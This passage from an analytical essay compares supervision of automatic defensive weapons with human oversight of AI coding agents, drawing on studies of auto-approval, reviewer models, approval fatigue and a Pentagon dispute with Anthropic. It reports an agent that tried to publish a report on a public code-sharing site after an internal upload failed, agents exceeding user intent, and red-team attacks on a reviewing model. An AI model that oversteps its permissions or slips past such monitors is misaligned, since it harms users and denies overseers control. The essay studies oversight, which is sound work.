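Governments have since shown that they can reverse a ban too. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and cited the need to defend their territory. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

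A border mine meets some of the limits that made ship guns acceptable, since it stays in one place and waits for an attacker to arrive. It does not meet the other two, because it targets people and can stay active for decades. An army can fence and map a minefield to keep civilians out, but no supervisor can stop a mine from exploding when somebody steps on it.

The withdrawals support the explanation based on threats more than the one based on practice. Finland and Poland had joined the treaty in 2012 and the Baltic states between 2003 and 2005, so their armies had spent more than a decade under the ban. Finland had destroyed about a million mines. Their governments still changed policy after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and they could justify the change by the Russian threat without citing ship guns as a precedent. But the threat did not determine the choice, since Norway also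 borders Russia and stayed in the treaty.

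## AI agents and the move from approval to supervision

Like the governments that left the mine ban, many people who use AI agents have stopped approving each action in advance, though they were not responding to a military threat. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software tools. A chatbot can suggest a command for the user to run, whereas an agent runs the command, reads the result and chooses its next step. A user who lets an agent do this without asking for approval has delegated authority to it, much as a captain does by switching a gun to automatic mode.

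The companies that sell agents can log every approval and interruption, and they have published some of the results. Much more is therefore publicly known about how people supervise agents than about how armed forces supervise their automatic weapons.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

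The figures may reflect differences between users as well as growing trust. Anthropic tracked people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that these users had moved from approving actions to monitoring them. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this conclusion. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions show that people are watching, but they are weak evidence that those people would notice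 a harmful command.

Most unattended work is short. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses separate data on Claude Code, puts the 99.9th percentile for whole sessions at 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, the user was active for at most 30% of the time. But length is a rough measure of delegation because some agents were just waiting, including one that ran for over three hours until automated tests finished.

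*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable data from OpenAI on its own agent, Codex. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since January. In the sample described in Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), that share was 25.6%. A model estimated the hours, which measure the size of the task, not how long the agent ran unattended.

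Greater delegation can reflect expertise rather than carelessness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and reports that each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts also succeeded more often. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Patriot crews, by contrast, came to rely on automatic mode while the army was cutting their training.

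### From permission prompts to automatic approval

A permission prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for approval, which puts it at level c on Sharkey's scale. An allow-list names actions the agent may take without asking, so the user decides in advance, as an Aegis crew does when it enters firing rules. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where the agent can work freely but needs permission to reach other files or the internet.

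Automatic approval adds a second model that reviews requests in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three stages:

- The software allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that match the user's narrower allow-rules.
- It allows edits inside the project folder, where the user can usually restore an earlier version.
- It sends everything else to the reviewing model, which sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the decision.

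If the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and a person takes over. The American directive similarly requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or get further input from its operator.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Approval of every action had been the default only six months before the August change, while the same shift took years with Patriot.

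OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to a similar feature in Codex, calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent gains no new permissions, but the user gives up a decision and moves from being in the loop to being on the loop.

For some users, the new mode increases oversight. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions had started with permission checks switched off, and that many users had written allow-rules so broad that they permitted almost anything. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports the same problem with another coding tool, whose developers responded by adding a sandbox. A fair comparison therefore has to measure the new mode against what users actually did before, which was often much less than reading every prompt.

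### How much one person can review

Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and a careful user needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take the user 100 minutes. If the agent stopped to wait for each answer, that hour of work would take two hours and 40 minutes.

A sandbox changes this calculation considerably. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from OpenAI's use of Codex, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The table applies these proportions to the agent above.

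| Arrangement | Requests to the user | Attention needed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 200 an hour | 100 minutes |
| Approve only actions outside the sandbox | About 14 an hour | About 7 minutes |
| The same, with ten agents | 144 an hour | 72 minutes |
| One agent with automatic review | About one every 17 hours | About 2 seconds |

The sandbox accounts for most of the saving, and a person still approves anything that could affect the world outside it. Seven minutes of review an hour is manageable, although a request every four minutes would interrupt other work. Automatic review becomes much more useful when someone runs ten agents or leaves one working overnight.

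The user also largely controls the volume. A developer can run fewer agents or let one wait, whereas a ship's crew cannot make four missiles arrive one at a time. Waiting means lost output, so the pressure is more to save labour than to survive.

### How well approval works

A person can approve an agent's action without examining it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

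Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed finished code, the figure was 61%. Code review can miss harmful actions because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code it produces. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve requests less carefully, and they did not compensate with more safeguards.

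In the same survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The navy, by contrast, reserved Aegis's fully automatic mode for a narrow emergency. But the survey responses are self-reports from volunteers, and the developers on critical systems may simply have used agents more intensively.

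Anthropic tested human approval before changing its default. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a command that looked clearly dangerous but did no harm if approved. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while the reviewing model blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more.

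The figures also show that a tired person would add little as a second check. The reviewing model missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment resisted bad advice far better, but they had to give their own answer first and expected to judge every case, whereas the testers had mostly seen harmless requests.

The experiment's setup favours the machine. The testers worked in an environment created for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. Anthropic also sells the product and wanted to make the new mode the default. Its comparison of real sessions also favours automatic mode, with unrequested serious harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of automatic ones. But a safety system had already flagged these sessions, and users had chosen their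 own mode, so the mode itself may not explain the difference.

Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to catch than real mistakes. The earlier engineering article reports a test of Anthropic's reviewing model on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what a user wanted. The model missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepted that someone who carefully reviewed every action might be worse off in automatic mode.

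### Automated cyber defence

Defending a computer network is the closest parallel to air defence, because an attack can move faster than staff can respond and the defender knows which machines need protection. Little public evidence shows how much authority defensive software has. In one documented example, OpenAI (2026) uses an AI agent to investigate alerts about unusual behaviour by Codex. The agent compares the user's request with the logged actions and approvals, then passes its analysis to the security team, whose members still decide what the alert means.

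To see how the authority could grow, suppose an intruder uses a stolen password at three in the morning and the company's software can respond in three ways.

| Response | Where it takes effect | Cost of a mistake | Defensive reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the login | The company's own system | An employee cannot work until someone checks | Strong |
| Isolate the machine from the network | The company's own network | Small for a laptop, serious for a machine that runs hospital equipment | Strong if the intruder is spreading, weaker if others depend on the machine |
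| Disable the server the attack came from | Somebody else's property | Possibly permanent damage to an innocent owner | Weak |

Blocking an employee's login keeps most of the limits that made ship guns acceptable. It protects a known place, responds to something already happening, and lasts only until a person reviews it. Staff can also reverse it in minutes, which is impossible with gunfire. Isolating a machine still affects only the company's own property, but the software may lack information about what the machine does. A sensible company would list the machines that only a person may disconnect, and would have to update the list whenever a machine's use changed.

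The defensive reason is weakest for the third response. Attackers often work through computers they have already broken into, so the server's address is poor evidence of who is responsible. The response is also much less urgent once the company has blocked the login and isolated the machine, because it then usually has time to contact the server's owner or the police. Acting at once is easier to justify if the server is still flooding the company with traffic, but an internet provider can often filter that traffic without touching the server.

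The same error rate also has very different effects depending on how the software responds. If it wrongly flags one login in 1,000 and staff log in 10,000 times a day, ten people a day have to call the help desk. If it responded to each flag by attacking a server, those errors could damage ten innocent owners' systems a day.

Directive 3000.09 would not settle any of this, even for a military network, because the US Department of Defense excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from it. The directive's senior review and the conditions of its widened defensive exemption therefore do not apply to them. Other laws and orders still govern military cyber operations, but this directive does not distinguish between blocking a login and disabling a server in another country.

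### Missile defence in the Anthropic dispute

Missile defence also came up in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a conversation in early December 2025 between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them.

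According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the contract language Anthropic had proposed would have allowed its models to support missile defence. Sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for this purpose.

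The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported conflicting accounts, but said the discussion took place at a meeting in January and described the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. There may have been two conversations, or one that was reported differently. No transcript appears to be public.

The two sides seem to have been fairly close on missile defence itself. Michael later told Pirate Wires that weapons in orbit would have about 90 seconds to find and hit a fast missile, too little time for people to do this, and that Anthropic was amenable on that point. He was describing Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, and linked the dispute to an earlier debate about it, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

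The larger disagreement was about other uses. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose", while Amodei argued that current AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026).

This is a rare public case of somebody using missile defence to challenge a general limit on AI in weapons, but it does not show that the argument worked. Anthropic says it accepted the defensive use and still refused the broader permission, which is roughly how Amoroso and Tamburrini would treat a ship's gun. A Pentagon official also gave Albergotti a different reason for wanting broad terms, saying that the dispute had nothing to do with autonomous weapons or surveillance and that the military could not run operations "by exception".

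The Pentagon later labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California found the label to be "unlawful retaliation" in August 2026. A narrower case was then still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported. The retaliation finding concerns the government's treatment of the company and does not settle when a weapon may fire without approval.

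### How far the comparison holds

| Point | Defensive weapons | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The attacker sets the deadline | The agent can usually wait |
| Volume | Several missiles or drones at once | Hundreds of actions an hour, often from several agents |
| Trust | Grew after Patriot's use in 1991 | Seems to grow with use, along with interruptions |
| Approval | Too little time to judge | Enough time, but too little attention |
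| Task | A few classes of target | Open-ended |
| Mistakes | A destroyed aircraft is lost | Users can reverse most actions |
| Records | Often secret | Detailed, but seldom read |
| Changes | Often take years | Can take weeks |

Defensive weapons and AI agents are most alike in how many decisions they give people to approve and in how nominal that approval can be. A Patriot operator with ten seconds to decide and a developer on the fiftieth prompt of the day may both approve something they have not really judged. More time would help the operator but probably not the developer, who already has enough time and chooses not to use it.

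A good record builds trust in AI agents much as it does in defensive weapons. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so some of that trust was justified. But a good record on past tasks is weak evidence about a new kind of task, just as success against Iraqi Scuds did not show how Patriot would respond to a returning Tornado.

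An agent is harder to limit than a gun because its work is open-ended. A Phalanx can fire at the wrong object, but it can't do anything other than fire. When one of Anthropic's agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and the reviewing model stopped it. An employee listing forbidden actions before requesting a simple upload might well not have anticipated this.

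Being able to reverse most actions helps less when an agent takes many of them. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents to be irreversible, but at 200 actions an hour, that would be about 13 in an eight-hour day. Many would be harmless, since the category includes ordinary emails to customers, but a user who reads only the final result would learn of a harmful one too late to prevent it.

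Logs help only if somebody reads them, and just 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Quick software changes have clearer benefits. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's reviewing model in a two-week trial. Engineers then strengthened the model, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. By contrast, nobody had fixed Patriot's known identification problems before 2003.

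Because the software is updated often, a permission can also outlast the version it was meant for. Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns jumped above 150 minutes soon after one new model came out, then settled near 90. Anthropic had seen no such jumps in its earlier data, so this may not happen with every release. But a user who granted broad permissions to the old model could have extended them to the new one without deciding to.

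The developers in these surveys describe fatigue, time pressure and growing confidence, and the companies cite fatigue and lost productivity. Neither group cites ship guns as a precedent, and nothing here suggests that developers copied the military. These reasons are a simpler explanation for the resemblance between a sailor and a developer than a norm that spread from one to the other.

### Conditions on an agent's authority

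The comparison with fixed defensive weapons supports tying an agent's authority to stated conditions, such as a particular folder, a list of permitted websites or a type of task. Developers seem to want this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to allow more autonomy, more than half of the answers were clear limits on the agent, visible actions or reversible results.

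Writing rules is not enough by itself, however. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared user-written rules with approval of each action and with automated review. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and the user-written rules blocked less unwanted behaviour than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when prompted, and they approved most of the actions that went too far. A rule is more useful if it decides in advance, for example by forbidding the agent to delete shared files.

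Authority also needs review when the conditions under which it was granted change, as the American directive requires for approved autonomous weapons. An agent would similarly ask for approval again after a major model update, or when it moves from test data to a live system. Salerno and colleagues add that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired.

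People may also judge better at an earlier stage, when the agent presents its plan. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they want a different result, so the gap does not prove that they catch more dangers at this stage. It does suggest that they think about the plans, and an Aegis captain's judgement also belongs at the planning stage.

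Armed forces could borrow a method from Anthropic, which measured its testers' vigilance by planting a dangerous command among ordinary ones. A navy could plant false tracks in exercises, without telling the crew which ones they were, and count how often the supervisor stopped the engagement. Repeating this with real threats would show how often supervisors stop shots they should allow.
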